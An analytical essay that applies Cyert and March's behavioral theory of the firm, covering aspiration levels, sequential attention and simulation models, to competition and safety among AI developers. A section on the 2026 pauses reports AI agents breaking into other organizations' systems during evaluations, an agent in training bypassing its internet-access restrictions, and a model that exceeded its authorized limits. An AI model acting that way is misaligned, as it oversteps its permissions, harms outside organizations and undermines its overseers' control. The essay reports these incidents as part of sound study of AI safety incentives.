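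Learning from failure is a harder explanation to apply to the large shipbuilders. A company that only avoided what had failed before wouldn't respond to poor results by building more capacity, because that puts more money into the activity that disappointed. The experiments are also hard to explain by learning, because participants could choose a safer option and had no record of failed projects to learn from. Learning may well explain much of the pattern in company returns, but it can't explain why people 50% below a target put more into a risky option than people 10% below it.

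The two explanations imply different choices if an AI laggard could adopt a proven method, for instance by licensing a rival's model, as Meta's managers reportedly discussed. A company that only wants to stop doing what failed would have good reason to take the license. Managers focused on reaching the aspiration level would take it if it closed the gap between performance and aspiration, but if it closed only half the gap, they might still prefer a riskier project that could close all of it.

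## Safety as a second goal with its own aspiration level

Under premise 4, more research risk brings more safety risk. Whether this happens in practice depends on how well a developer tests what it builds, and therefore on how much attention its managers give to safety. In Cyert and March's theory, safety can be a goal with its own aspiration level, so a company can fall short of its safety aspiration while beating every rival on capability.

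### How bold research could become dangerous

The safety risk of a released model depends roughly on two things:

safety risk = chance of a dangerous flaw × chance that testing misses it

Suppose a routine model has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw, and thorough testing misses 10% of such flaws. Its safety risk is then 0.5%. A model with a new architecture might have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and tests written for older models might miss 20% of such flaws, for a risk of 2%. But if the developer rushes the routine model's tests and misses 60% of flaws, that model's risk rises to 3%, which is higher than the new model's.

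Premise 4 therefore needs a reason why research risk would raise one of these chances, and time is an obvious candidate. Suppose a developer has promised a release in 12 weeks and needs 4 weeks for testing. A routine project takes 6 to 8 weeks, which always leaves enough time to test. A new approach also takes 7 weeks on average, but it could take anywhere from 3 to 11, and in the worst case only one week is left for testing. The developer could postpone the release, but it will be reluctant to if it is already behind.

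Research and safety also compete for staff, because a developer needs the people who understand a new system best both to make it work and to find its faults. But a safety team can lose staff even when the developer does no bold research, as Google's did after ChatGPT appeared.

Bold research can also lead to behavior that nobody thought to test, including dangerous capabilities the developer hasn't prepared for. The earlier example compared a routine project with a new approach that has more varied results but no average gain. If a model 5 points more capable than today's could carry out serious cyberattacks, the routine project would have a 0.003% chance of producing such a model, and the new approach would have a 10.6% chance.

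On the other hand, half of the new approach's possible results are models worse than the current one, and the developer would probably never release those. Some bold research is also about safety. An untried method for detecting deception by a model carries a lot of research risk but would reduce safety risk if it worked. Premise 4 is most plausible for bold projects that aim at greater capability, have a fixed release date and rely on old tests.

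Withholding a model doesn't remove all the danger, because a developer can still cause harm while training or evaluating it. The incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work in 2026 happened at those stages.

### Attending to one goal at a time

Cyert and March expected managers to handle conflicting goals through sequential attention, working on one goal until results are good enough and then moving to another. Managers may turn to safety because capability is satisfactory, or because a safety failure has become their most pressing problem. Gaba and Joseph, in *Content and process*, explain that sequential attention saves mental effort and reduces conflict inside the company, since nobody has to decide, for example, how many lost sales a safer product is worth. They cite research, including a 2008 study by Greve, in which companies reacted to poor results on a less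 important goal only when results on a more important goal were satisfactory.

Suppose a developer wants a capability score of at least 150 and safeguards that block at least 95% of test attacks. Its model scores 148, and its safeguards block 90%. Managers who put capability first will work on the score until it reaches 150 and then turn to the safeguards. But if a rival's new model raises their capability goal to 153 in the meantime, they will still be behind, and if the goal keeps rising, they may never get to the safeguards.

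Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, used simulations to study why managers might do better by ignoring some of their goals. When simulated employees had to pursue many weakly related goals at once, they seldom found a change that helped with all of them, so they kept doing what they were already doing. For example, if a change has a 50% chance of helping with each goal, independently of the others, it has only a 3% chance of helping with all of five. Ethiraj and Levinthal found that organizations could overcome this problem by focusing on one goal, changing the goal over time or giving each department different goals, and that doing so improved performance across the full set of goals.

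When managers attend to one goal at a time, a serious accident can happen while they are busy with something other than safety. Giving safety to a separate department avoids some of this problem, because a developer's safety team can work on it all the time, even when the chief executive is worried about a rival. Greve's *Structuring the situation* includes safety among the goals that organizations treat separately. Sequential attention would then matter mainly when the safety team and the product team disagree about staff or a release date and senior managers have to settle it.

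Managers also don't always rank their goals in the same order. Gaba and Joseph describe a study by Rowley and colleagues of how companies reacted to public corporate governance ratings. Companies with poor profits and poor ratings were the least likely to adopt practices that would raise their ratings. If AI developers treat safety as these companies treated their ratings, the ones that are behind will neglect it. But managers may give safety priority if they think an accident could destroy the company.

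### Evidence from railroads and airlines

Transport companies are useful for testing these ideas because they have profits to compare with a target and accidents that outsiders can count. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analyzed the accident costs of large American (Class 1) freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They treated a railroad's accident rate as a result with its own aspiration level. When the rate differed from that level, the railroad benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from other railroads' experience.

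Baum and Dahlin took this as evidence that organizations search locally when their results are near the aspiration level and more widely when results are well above or below it. Because the wider search also happened when safety was unusually good, a shortfall can't be the only cause. The study is still useful for premise 4, because the wider search meant learning from other companies' accidents, which involves little risk.

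An AI developer can learn from a rival's accident only if someone publishes what happened. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways companies learn from accidents: analyzing their own, imitating how others responded to theirs, adopting the recommendations of outside investigators, and following new rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry. The last two require someone outside the companies to investigate.

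Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, asked how an airline's profits affect its accidents. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, the risk was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target, and it fell by about 7% for every 10% by which profits differed from the target in either direction. Setting the risk at the target to 100 gives this pattern:

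| Profit compared with target | 20% below | 10% below | On target | 10% above | 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | 86 | 93 | 100 | 93 | 86 |

This could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether profitable airlines are safer. Accidents would rise with profits in a sample made up mostly of airlines below their targets, and fall with profits in a sample mostly above them. A straight line through all five columns would show no relationship.

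In The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), Madsen said that people who might narrowly miss a target tend to take a few more risks or act less carefully. He didn't think managers consciously cut safety spending to hit the target. The accidents in his data ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, but he found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. The study can't rule out other causes, such as closer scrutiny of airlines in financial trouble, and Madsen called the effect very small.

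If AI developers behave the same way, safety risk will peak at a different point from research risk. Bold research makes most sense for a developer too far behind to catch up by ordinary means, while haste can only close a small gap. At the rate the best score on Epoch's index has been rising, skipping two weeks of testing gains a developer roughly half a point. That might let it overtake a rival who is barely ahead, but it would barely have helped Meta after Llama 4. By this reasoning, the developer most tempted to cut its testing short is a close second, or a leader who can see a rival catching up.

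In a study reported by Corvinus University of Budapest, airlines that were more profitable, had more cash and spent heavily on maintenance had fewer accidents. On that evidence, the airlines in the worst financial position would be the most dangerous, so Madsen's different pattern is not settled even for airlines.

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve published a study in 2019 of how airlines change their fleets after an accident, which they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Replacing an aircraft model with a poor safety record is expensive, because the airline sells the old aircraft at a discount and buys its replacement at a premium. They combined data on the world's passenger fleets with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased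 their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with worse records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable ones.

Managers who put profit first would have done the opposite, dealing with poor profits before paying for a new fleet. Gaba and Greve conclude that shortfalls on several goals make managers worry about the company's survival, so they prioritize the goal they think matters most for it. A profitable airline could survive the scandal of another accident, but a weak one might not. The weak airlines might instead have sold aircraft to raise cash, as Kuusela and colleagues found struggling companies often do. But they were also more likely to replace the aircraft they sold, which wouldn't make sense if they only wanted money.

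Weak airlines could still be more dangerous overall. Gaba and Greve accept that safety tends to decline when margins are low, and suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. Those managers know what an accident would mean for the company, but the people who do the daily work may be short of time. An AI developer's executives could likewise postpone a dangerous model while an overworked team makes mistakes setting up its tests.

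Premise 4 depends crucially on whether managers at AI companies see safety as a condition of survival, as managers at the airlines Gaba and Greve studied apparently did, or as something to improve when business is going well. Their view could differ by type of harm. A developer may face lawsuits within weeks if its model attacks another company's computers, but it may never suffer for adding slightly to a risk shared by the whole industry.

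### Taking safety standards from rivals

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. Nine also give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development.

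A threshold of this sort works like a fixed aspiration level, which matters because other aspiration levels drift. Take Cyert and March's rule for revising a goal, with the same weights as in the OpenAI example, and apply it to serious safety incidents. Suppose a company considers 1 incident a year acceptable, but has 4, while its rivals average 3:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.5

After one bad year, the company considers 2.5 incidents acceptable, so it would count 2 incidents the following year as a success, even though a fixed limit would still be 1. The acceptable number rises faster when rivals have poor records.

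Some developers have nevertheless allowed for comparison with rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download, while Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which may not include rivals' models.

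OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change, to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information supporting that claim. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would revise its rules, so the clause may not survive in this form.

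Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the new version still allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the government. From October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate.

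Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is close to sequential attention with capability first, because a company that follows it will consider pausing, its most expensive safety measure, only when it is well ahead.

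Anthropic and OpenAI had justified their earlier clauses by arguing that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Anthropic expected the added risk from lowering its safeguards to be small. Williams and colleagues grant that this sounds reasonable, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little if a second becomes equally helpful. They also suspect that companies worry that being stricter than their rivals would put them at a disadvantage, though none gave this as a reason in its framework.

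They object that a company could rarely know enough to use such a clause properly. It would have to establish how capable the rival's model is, how good that model's safeguards are and what would happen to total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it couldn't be certain whether its own model had passed a threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder still, because some safeguards are secret or invisible to users.

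The reasoning about the terrorist also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that he knows the dangerous model exists, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. It works even less well for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second such model exposes more people to it. And if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

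Williams and colleagues think these comparisons could erode safety standards even if companies made them accurately. One careless developer could set the standard for everyone, or many small increases in risk could add up. Suppose six companies each lower their safeguards once a year, and each change raises total risk by 2%, which they all consider small. Total risk would be 13% higher after one year and 61% higher after four.

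In ordinary competition, a company that compares itself with better rivals has a reason to improve. Under the clauses that Williams and colleagues reproduce, however, a rival with weaker safeguards can lower a company's safety standard, but one with stronger safeguards doesn't raise it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its standard could fall, though not by much if that developer has almost no safeguards. Williams and colleagues don't report any company using such a clause, so the erosion they describe is a risk rather than something they observed.

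### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during evaluations. Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The company also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

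These pauses look like problemistic search with safety as the goal. Both companies looked for a remedy close to the symptom, in the training and testing where the incidents had occurred. Once OpenAI thought it had done enough, it returned to its other goals. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting the large training run.

OpenAI's search then widened. On September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped that run and would pause other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents instead. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026)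 that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

The four-premise argument doesn't predict any of this. It concerns companies that fall behind on capability, but these two were among the leaders, and they took less risk. Their behavior is easier to understand if safety is a second goal, because they could be satisfied with their capability and still fall well short on safety.

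It's harder to say which goal OpenAI's managers put first. If they put capability first, they should turn to safety only when they are ahead. But Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on September 22, ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. By that measure, OpenAI gave up a release while it was behind. That decision fits Gaba and Greve's account better, because a model that exceeds its authority could cause a scandal or a lawsuit that threatens the company. The managers may also have looked at other measures on which they were doing well, or cared about the harm itself.

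Anthropic had led Epoch's index by less than a point in June, so it probably paused some of its work without the significant lead that its new policy required for a full pause. But pausing a few training environments is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop altogether.

A company that maximized its expected payoff might have paused too. Each incident gave managers new evidence that their controls were weaker than they had thought, and another break-in could be very expensive. The belief-based account of search would therefore predict a similar response without any aspiration level for safety. A better test would be an incident that revealed nothing new about a company's controls but pushed its number of incidents for the year above a limit it had set in advance.

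OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1, and soon after Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI may have ended its search because it had found a remedy, or because its attention had moved back to its rival. The release date alone is consistent with both explanations. Internal test results would help distinguish them, especially if they showed whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

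## Simulation models of firms that search and adapt their aspirations

When an AI developer releases a better model, it raises the standard for every rival that measures itself against the leader. The rivals may respond with better models, which could push the first developer below its aspiration level. The four premises describe how one company responds to one shortfall. Researchers in Cyert and March's tradition study where a long series of responses leads by using simulations, in which a computer applies the same decision rules repeatedly.

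### Why the theory became a program

Cyert and March's firm does things in a certain order and chooses its next step according to whether the last one worked. Economists therefore can't find its output by solving a profit equation, as they can for a firm they assume maximizes profit. To deal with this complexity, *Models in a behavioral theory of the firm* (Cyert, Feigenbaum and March, 1959) uses a computer program to model two competing companies. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who later became a pioneer of AI, had presented the paper to the American Economic Association in December 1958.

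Writing a program also forces modelers to be exact about how a company learns from experience, because the code must specify which number changes and by how much. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* finds routines, organizational memory and rules for adjusting aspiration levels in the model's code, and calls the model arguably the first computational one to put such ideas inside a substantial theory.

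*Computational Analysis of Firms' Organization and Strategic Behaviour* quotes Cohen and Cyert's 1961 definition of a computer model, in which the computer derives the conclusions by carrying out the processes described in the assumptions, so nobody has to solve equations. The drawback is that each run covers only the parameter values entered, while an algebraic solution can cover every value at once.

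### A race small enough to work by hand

Every simulation of this kind has state variables, which describe the current situation, and an update rule, which turns one round's situation into the next. In a simple example with two AI developers, A and B, the only state variables are their capability scores, which start at 100 for A and 98 for B. In each round, a developer below its aspiration level gambles and gains or loses 4 points, while a developer at or above it does routine work and gains 1. Both act at the same time.

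Suppose that each developer's aspiration level is the other's current score, and that the gambles come out as +4, −4, +4 and −4:

| Round | Who gambles | Result of gamble | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 98 |
| 1 | B | +4 | 101 | 102 |
| 2 | A | −4 | 97 | 103 |
| 3 | A | +4 | 101 | 104 |
| 4 | A | −4 | 97 | 105 |

B's successful gamble in the first round puts A behind, and A spends the rest of the race trying to catch up. If each developer's aspiration level is its own last score instead, neither ever falls short of it. Both add 1 point a round and finish at 104 and 102 without gambling.

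The final scores of 97 and 105 depend on the draws, as does A's doing most of the gambling. If the fourth draw had been +4, both developers would have finished at 105 and stopped gambling for good, since tied developers each add 1 and stay tied. Whenever the scores differ, exactly one developer is behind and gambles. From these starting scores, no sequence of draws produces a tie before the end of the fourth round, so someone gambles in all four rounds. In the version with historical aspirations, neither developer gambles, so the outcome doesn't depend on draws.

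If gains and losses are equally likely, so are the 16 possible sequences of four draws. Averaged over them, the higher score ends at 105.4 and the lower one at 96.6. The rivalry therefore raises the best score slightly above the 104 that routine work would have reached, while the developer that ends up behind finishes well below 102.

These results assume that a failed gamble makes a developer's model worse. A real developer would usually keep its old model, so after a draw of −4 it would lose only the point it could have gained from routine work. The gamble would then bring 2 points on average, compared with 1 from routine work, and a developer that only wanted the highest average score would gamble even when it was ahead. Gambling by a developer that was behind would therefore no longer be evidence of an aspiration level.

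### Two can manufacturers

Cyert and colleagues based their program on American Can and its smaller rival, Continental Can. According to *The American Can Case* (Flath, 1980), these were the two major companies in American can manufacturing, which was highly concentrated throughout the first half of the twentieth century. The program simulates a former monopolist and a newcomer that has split off from it.

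The state variables for each company are its last output, its profit goal, and its estimates of demand, of its own costs and of how its rival will react. In each period, the company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It predicts its rival's reaction and revises its estimates of demand and cost.
2. It sets a profit goal based on its past profits.
3. It looks for an output that would meet the goal.
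4. If it finds none, it looks for ways to cut costs.
5. If that isn't enough, it takes another look at its estimate of demand.
6. If it still can't meet the goal, it lowers the goal.
7. It sets its output, and the output of both companies together determines the price.

Suppose the company expects the price to be 100 minus total output, and expects its rival to produce 30 units. If its unit cost is 40, it would earn (30 − q) × q by producing q units, which peaks at 225 when q is 15. With a profit goal of 200, it would have no reason to cut its costs. With a goal of 250, no output would meet the goal, so it would look for savings. If it cuts its unit cost to 38, it can earn 256 by producing 16 units, and the search ends.

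A maximizing company would have made that saving already. In the program, the saving is available because costs creep up while a company is meeting its goals, creating slack. After a bad year, the company first looks for costs to cut, then turns to a more optimistic forecast, and only then considers lowering its goal.

Cyert and colleagues found that the simulated companies' market shares and relative profits reasonably resembled those of the real ones. This is modest evidence, since the program contains many adjustable numbers and they had only two companies to match. The program also leaves out antitrust law. Flath describes how the government sued both companies in 1946 for tying sales of cans to their can-closing machines.

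Cyert and March's 1963 book describes another program with two competing companies that set their own prices and advertising. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* used that program to test how much each routine matters, making the two companies identical except for one routine, such as how strongly a company adjusts its price after missing its profit goal. Companies that reacted more strongly had higher costs. If this carries over to AI, a developer that reorganizes every time it loses the lead would have higher costs, even when each reorganization seems sensible by itself.

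### Refining or inventing

The can companies look for savings but never invent anything. *A model of adaptive organizational search* (Levinthal and March, 1981) lets the firm try to improve its technology by searching either for refinements, which are small changes to what it already does, or for innovations, which are less predictable and may be much better or worse.

The state variables are the firm's goal, the performance of its current technology, its tendency to use each kind of search, and its skill at each kind. After every period, the firm moves its goal toward its recent results. It also shifts toward the kinds of search that have worked well and away from those that have disappointed, and it gets better at the kinds it uses. All three kinds of learning happen together, so the firm judges whether a search succeeded against a changing goal.

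The main result is that initially identical firms can become very different because of early luck. Suppose two developers each spend half their search budget on innovation, and each success moves 10% of the budget toward innovation while each failure moves 10% away. If the first developer gets lucky and succeeds twice while the second fails twice, the first will spend 70% on innovation and the second 30%. The second developer then gets less practice at innovating, which makes its next attempt more likely to fail. An outsider might think the first developer is bold by nature and the second cautious, although neither started with such a preference.

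What a firm learns also depends on how high it sets its aspiration level. In *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, a person must repeatedly choose between options without knowing how much each one pays. In one example, the better option pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the worse one between 0 and 1, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone with an aspiration level of 1 counts half the payments from the better option as successes and none of those from the worse one. Someone with an aspiration level of 0.75 counts 75% of the payments from the better option as successes and 25% of those from the worse one. If that person tries both options equally often, a quarter of the successes come from the worse one, which makes it harder to tell which option is better.

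In the study's model, the person with the higher standard therefore settles on the better option sooner. Laboratory experiments in which people chose between research investments gave the same result. People with a high aspiration level explored less than people with a moderate one, and tried a narrower set of options when they did explore. This helped them while conditions were stable but slowed their recovery when the researchers changed which option was best.

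That fits poorly with premise 3, which implies that people who keep missing a demanding target will explore more. The difference seems to be that these people had to learn what their options were worth, whereas in most of the experiments behind premise 3 the researcher tells people the odds. An AI developer choosing between a familiar training method and an untried one is somewhere between these two situations, because it has plenty of experience with the first method and very little with the second.

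### A random walk between two reference points

March and Shapira's 1992 model leaves technology out altogether and follows only the amount of risk over many rounds. The state variables are the decision maker's resources, the aspiration level, the survival point and which of the two points has the decision maker's attention. A simple version of the update rule is:

new resources = old resources + s × Z

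s = k × distance from the point in focus

Z is again a random draw from the standard normal distribution, so s is the amount of risk taken. Anyone whose resources fall below the survival point drops out.

Suppose that k is 0.5, the aspiration level is 100, the survival point is 80, and a developer has resources of 84. If the developer watches its aspiration level, it is 16 points away, so s is 8. It then has a 30.9% chance of ruin in the next round and a 2.3% chance of reaching 100. If it watches the survival point instead, it is 4 points away, so s is 2. Its chance of ruin falls to 2.3%, and its chance of reaching 100 is practically zero.

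A developer that always focuses on the survival point takes less risk as it gets closer to that point, which keeps its chance of ruin at 2.3% a round, but it still has only a 63% chance of lasting 20 rounds. A developer that focuses on its aspiration level instead takes more risk with every loss, so a bad run tends to end in either recovery or ruin. If its aspiration level also adapts to its results, this extra risk-taking fades as the aspiration level falls.

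The main result is that risk appetite need not be a fixed trait. The mix of decision makers also changes over time, because the losers that took the most risk drop out. A researcher who studies only surviving companies would therefore underestimate how much risk companies take when they are far behind. AI developers that ran out of money or sold themselves to a larger company are missing from today's leaderboards for the same reason.

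### Satisficing firms in a market that selects

March and Shapira's decision makers don't compete with one another, but Sidney Winter had already considered satisficing firms that share a market in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971). Winter argued that such an industry can still reach the outcome economists expect from maximizing firms, because profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink. But this requires a remnant of firms that keep trying new methods even when they don't need to, since otherwise every firm might settle for a method that happened to be good enough.

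Richard Nelson and Winter developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their simulation of economic growth, a firm's state consists of its capital and its production technique. A firm keeps its technique if its return on capital meets a target of 16%. Otherwise it searches, either by trying a technique close to its own or by copying another firm, and it switches only if the new technique is more profitable at current wages. Each firm's capital then grows or shrinks according to its profits.

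Nelson and Winter compared the simulated economy with American data for 1909 to 1949. Output, wages and capital per worker moved in broadly similar ways, even though no firm in the simulation maximized anything. Economists had used the same data to support a model of maximizing firms. A good fit to industry totals therefore can't show how individual firms make decisions, and trends in AI benchmarks probably can't show how individual AI developers make theirs.

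Selection can be strong even when no firm changes what it does. Suppose two firms start with equal capital, and one grows by 10% a year while the other shrinks by 4%. After ten years, the first has about 80% of their combined capital. But Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, point out that when firms are still learning, a stable search strategy doesn't necessarily produce stable performance. Since selection depends on current results, it can eliminate a slow starter whose strategy would have done best later.

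In AI, selection acts very unevenly, as the contrast between Stability AI and Meta suggests. Winter's remnant also matters for premise 2. If several developers keep searching even when they are ahead, because their staff want to or because they have promised investors a particular technology, the best score will keep rising without any shortfall to prompt the search. Other developers will then fall behind a leader that isn't reacting to them.

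### Accepting a worse result to reach a better one

In March and Shapira's model, a bold move is a random draw, and a developer can make the same draw from any position. Real developers start from what they have already built. Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, represent this by giving each firm a list of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain kind of chip. A firm can change only one choice at a time. The effect of each choice may depend on several others, so a change that would help after other choices have changed may do harm now.

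Researchers picture a firm's search as movement across a rugged landscape, in which height stands for performance and neighboring positions differ by one choice. A firm that accepts only improvements climbs to a nearby peak and stays there, even if the peak is low. Zeijen and colleagues replace that rule with two social reference points. For example, a firm may want to be in the top 25% of the population and refuse to fall into the bottom 25%.

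The state variables are each firm's choices and the resulting performance. A firm in the top group doesn't move. Any other firm looks at all the positions one change away. If one of them would put it in the top group, it moves there. If none would, it moves to any of them that keeps it out of the bottom group, even if its performance falls. If every change would put it in the bottom group, it stays where it is.

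When 100 firms all follow this rule, many eventually find the highest peaks, although none aims higher than the top quarter. Each firm that improves raises the performance needed to stay in the top group, so firms that were satisfied start searching again. The performance needed to stay out of the bottom group also rises, which leaves fewer acceptable positions, and some firms get stuck.

Zeijen and colleagues give the example of Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. When the iPhone appeared, the company added a clickable screen and an app store but was reluctant to give up its physical keyboard because it expected performance to suffer too much. In their terms, the company's lower reference point kept it in the wrong part of the landscape.

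The aspiration level matters most in the first few rounds, but long-run results depend mainly on how much decline a firm will tolerate. If all firms tolerate almost any decline, they can all eventually find the best position, provided each wants to beat at least about 40% of the others. Firms that want only the top result but refuse to accept even a temporary decline do worst.

Competition changes which reference points work best. Zeijen and colleagues ran a version with 90 firms in nine groups, each group with its own pair of reference points. In every round, new firms replaced five existing ones, and weak performers were more likely to be replaced. Firms that aimed for the top 25% and refused to fall into the bottom 25% survived best. Firms that wanted to be first but would accept almost any result searched too much, while firms whose two reference points were close together searched too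 little. When only one firm left per round, the unambitious and very tolerant firms did best after about 500 rounds.

An AI developer that wants to replace its usual model design may face the same kind of choice. The new design will probably score lower until the developer has adapted its data, chips and training methods to it. A developer that must match its rivals every few months can't accept that temporary drop, however much it wants the lead. The simulation model therefore gives another reason why a company with slack can pursue bolder research.

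Firms in this model, though, see exactly how well a neighboring position performs before they move, so they knowingly accept a loss now for the chance of finding something better later. They take a research risk over a long series of moves but none in any single move, so the model isn't really about gambling, and its results bear more on premise 2 than on premise 3.

### How satisficing rivals can end up cooperating

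In all these models, one firm's success tends to make life harder for the others. In some situations, rivals would both do better by holding back, and satisficing can help them do so. Suppose two developers repeatedly choose between testing a model thoroughly and rushing its release, with these payoffs (A's is first):

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

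If they played only once, each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Both would then get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each developer is satisfied with a payoff of 2 or more. A satisfied developer repeats its last choice, and a dissatisfied one switches half the time. If both rush, both are dissatisfied, and there is a 25% chance that both switch to testing. If only one switches, it gets 0 and eventually goes back to rushing. If both test, each gets 3, so both are satisfied and keep testing. Starting from a round in which both rush, they take eight rounds on average to reach this outcome.

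Developers can do this without trust, promises or any understanding of the game, but they need suitable aspiration levels. Developers satisfied with a payoff of 1 would keep rushing forever, and those that demanded 4 would abandon even mutual testing. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo, 1998) lets aspirations adapt. The state variables are each player's last action and aspiration level. Players become more likely to switch actions as their disappointment grows, and they slowly move their aspirations toward the payoffs they receive. Small random shocks occasionally disturb those aspirations. If aspirations adapt slowly enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. If aspirations adapted quickly, players who kept getting 1 would soon accept it.

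Huw Dixon reached a similar result for whole markets in *Keeping Up with the Joneses* (2000). He modeled an economy of many separate markets, each with two firms, in which a firm experiments if its profit is below the average for the whole economy. With the payoffs above, two rivals who undercut each other would earn less than average once some other pairs had begun to cooperate, so they would keep changing their behavior. A cooperating pair never has to change, because each firm earns 3 and no pair can average more than that. Cooperation therefore spreads to every market. In ordinary markets this hurts customers, who pay higher prices.

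Comparison with a direct rival has the opposite effect in this example. If each developer's aspiration level is the other's payoff, two developers who both rush get 1 each, so neither is behind and neither changes. A developer that starts testing alone gets 0 while its rival gets 5, and soon goes back to rushing. Premise 1 therefore matters for safety even without bold research, because developers that judge themselves by each other can get stuck in an outcome that is bad for both. A developer that based its aspiration level on its own past results, or on what companies in other industries earn, would have more reason to try something else.

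*Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents* simulates firms that adjust output by trial and error. It also finds that the firms' measure of success matters, since this determines whether they end up competing or producing as little as a monopolist would. Prietula and Watson (2008), in *When behavior matters*, compared the program from Cyert and March's 1963 book, in which firms set prices and advertising, with a version in which both firms chose their best strategies. Cyert and March's firms didn't learn to cooperate, and they priced much like non-cooperating optimizing firms but advertised less.

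Applying these games to AI safety requires a large extrapolation. The players see their payoffs after every round, while a developer that skips tests may not learn for years whether it did any damage. Testing and rushing might also bring the same revenue in most years, in which case neither choice would disappoint developers and they wouldn't learn anything.

### Fitting a model to a handful of developers

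To apply even the two-developer race to real companies, a researcher would have to choose seven numbers: an average and a spread for each of the two kinds of project, two weights in the formula for the aspiration level, and a survival point. The researcher would also have to decide who belongs in the reference group. Epoch's table contains only nine changes of leading company to guide these choices. Worse, it records scores and release dates but not which projects were gambles, so it lacks data on the behavior that the model is supposed to explain.

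With that much freedom, a researcher could probably find values that reproduce the past almost exactly. Those values would be little help in predicting the next release, because others would fit the past equally well and lead to different predictions. *A Modified Simulation of Cyert, Feigenbaum, and March's Duopoly Model* (Tuckman and Holmblad, 1972) varied managers' rules of thumb and economic conditions. Running the program with many different values in the same way would at least show which conclusions depend on the values chosen.

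One remedy is to take the numbers from other studies, such as the experiments with imaginary companies, which give an estimate of how strongly people respond to a larger shortfall. Evolutionary models have a similar advantage when researchers fit them to laboratory races, in which many people play the same game. But the numbers are only as reliable as the studies they come from. According to *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, little more than half the studies in the 2018 review by Posen and his co-authors supported the claim that a shortfall triggers search, so researchers could disagree even about whether the effect exists.

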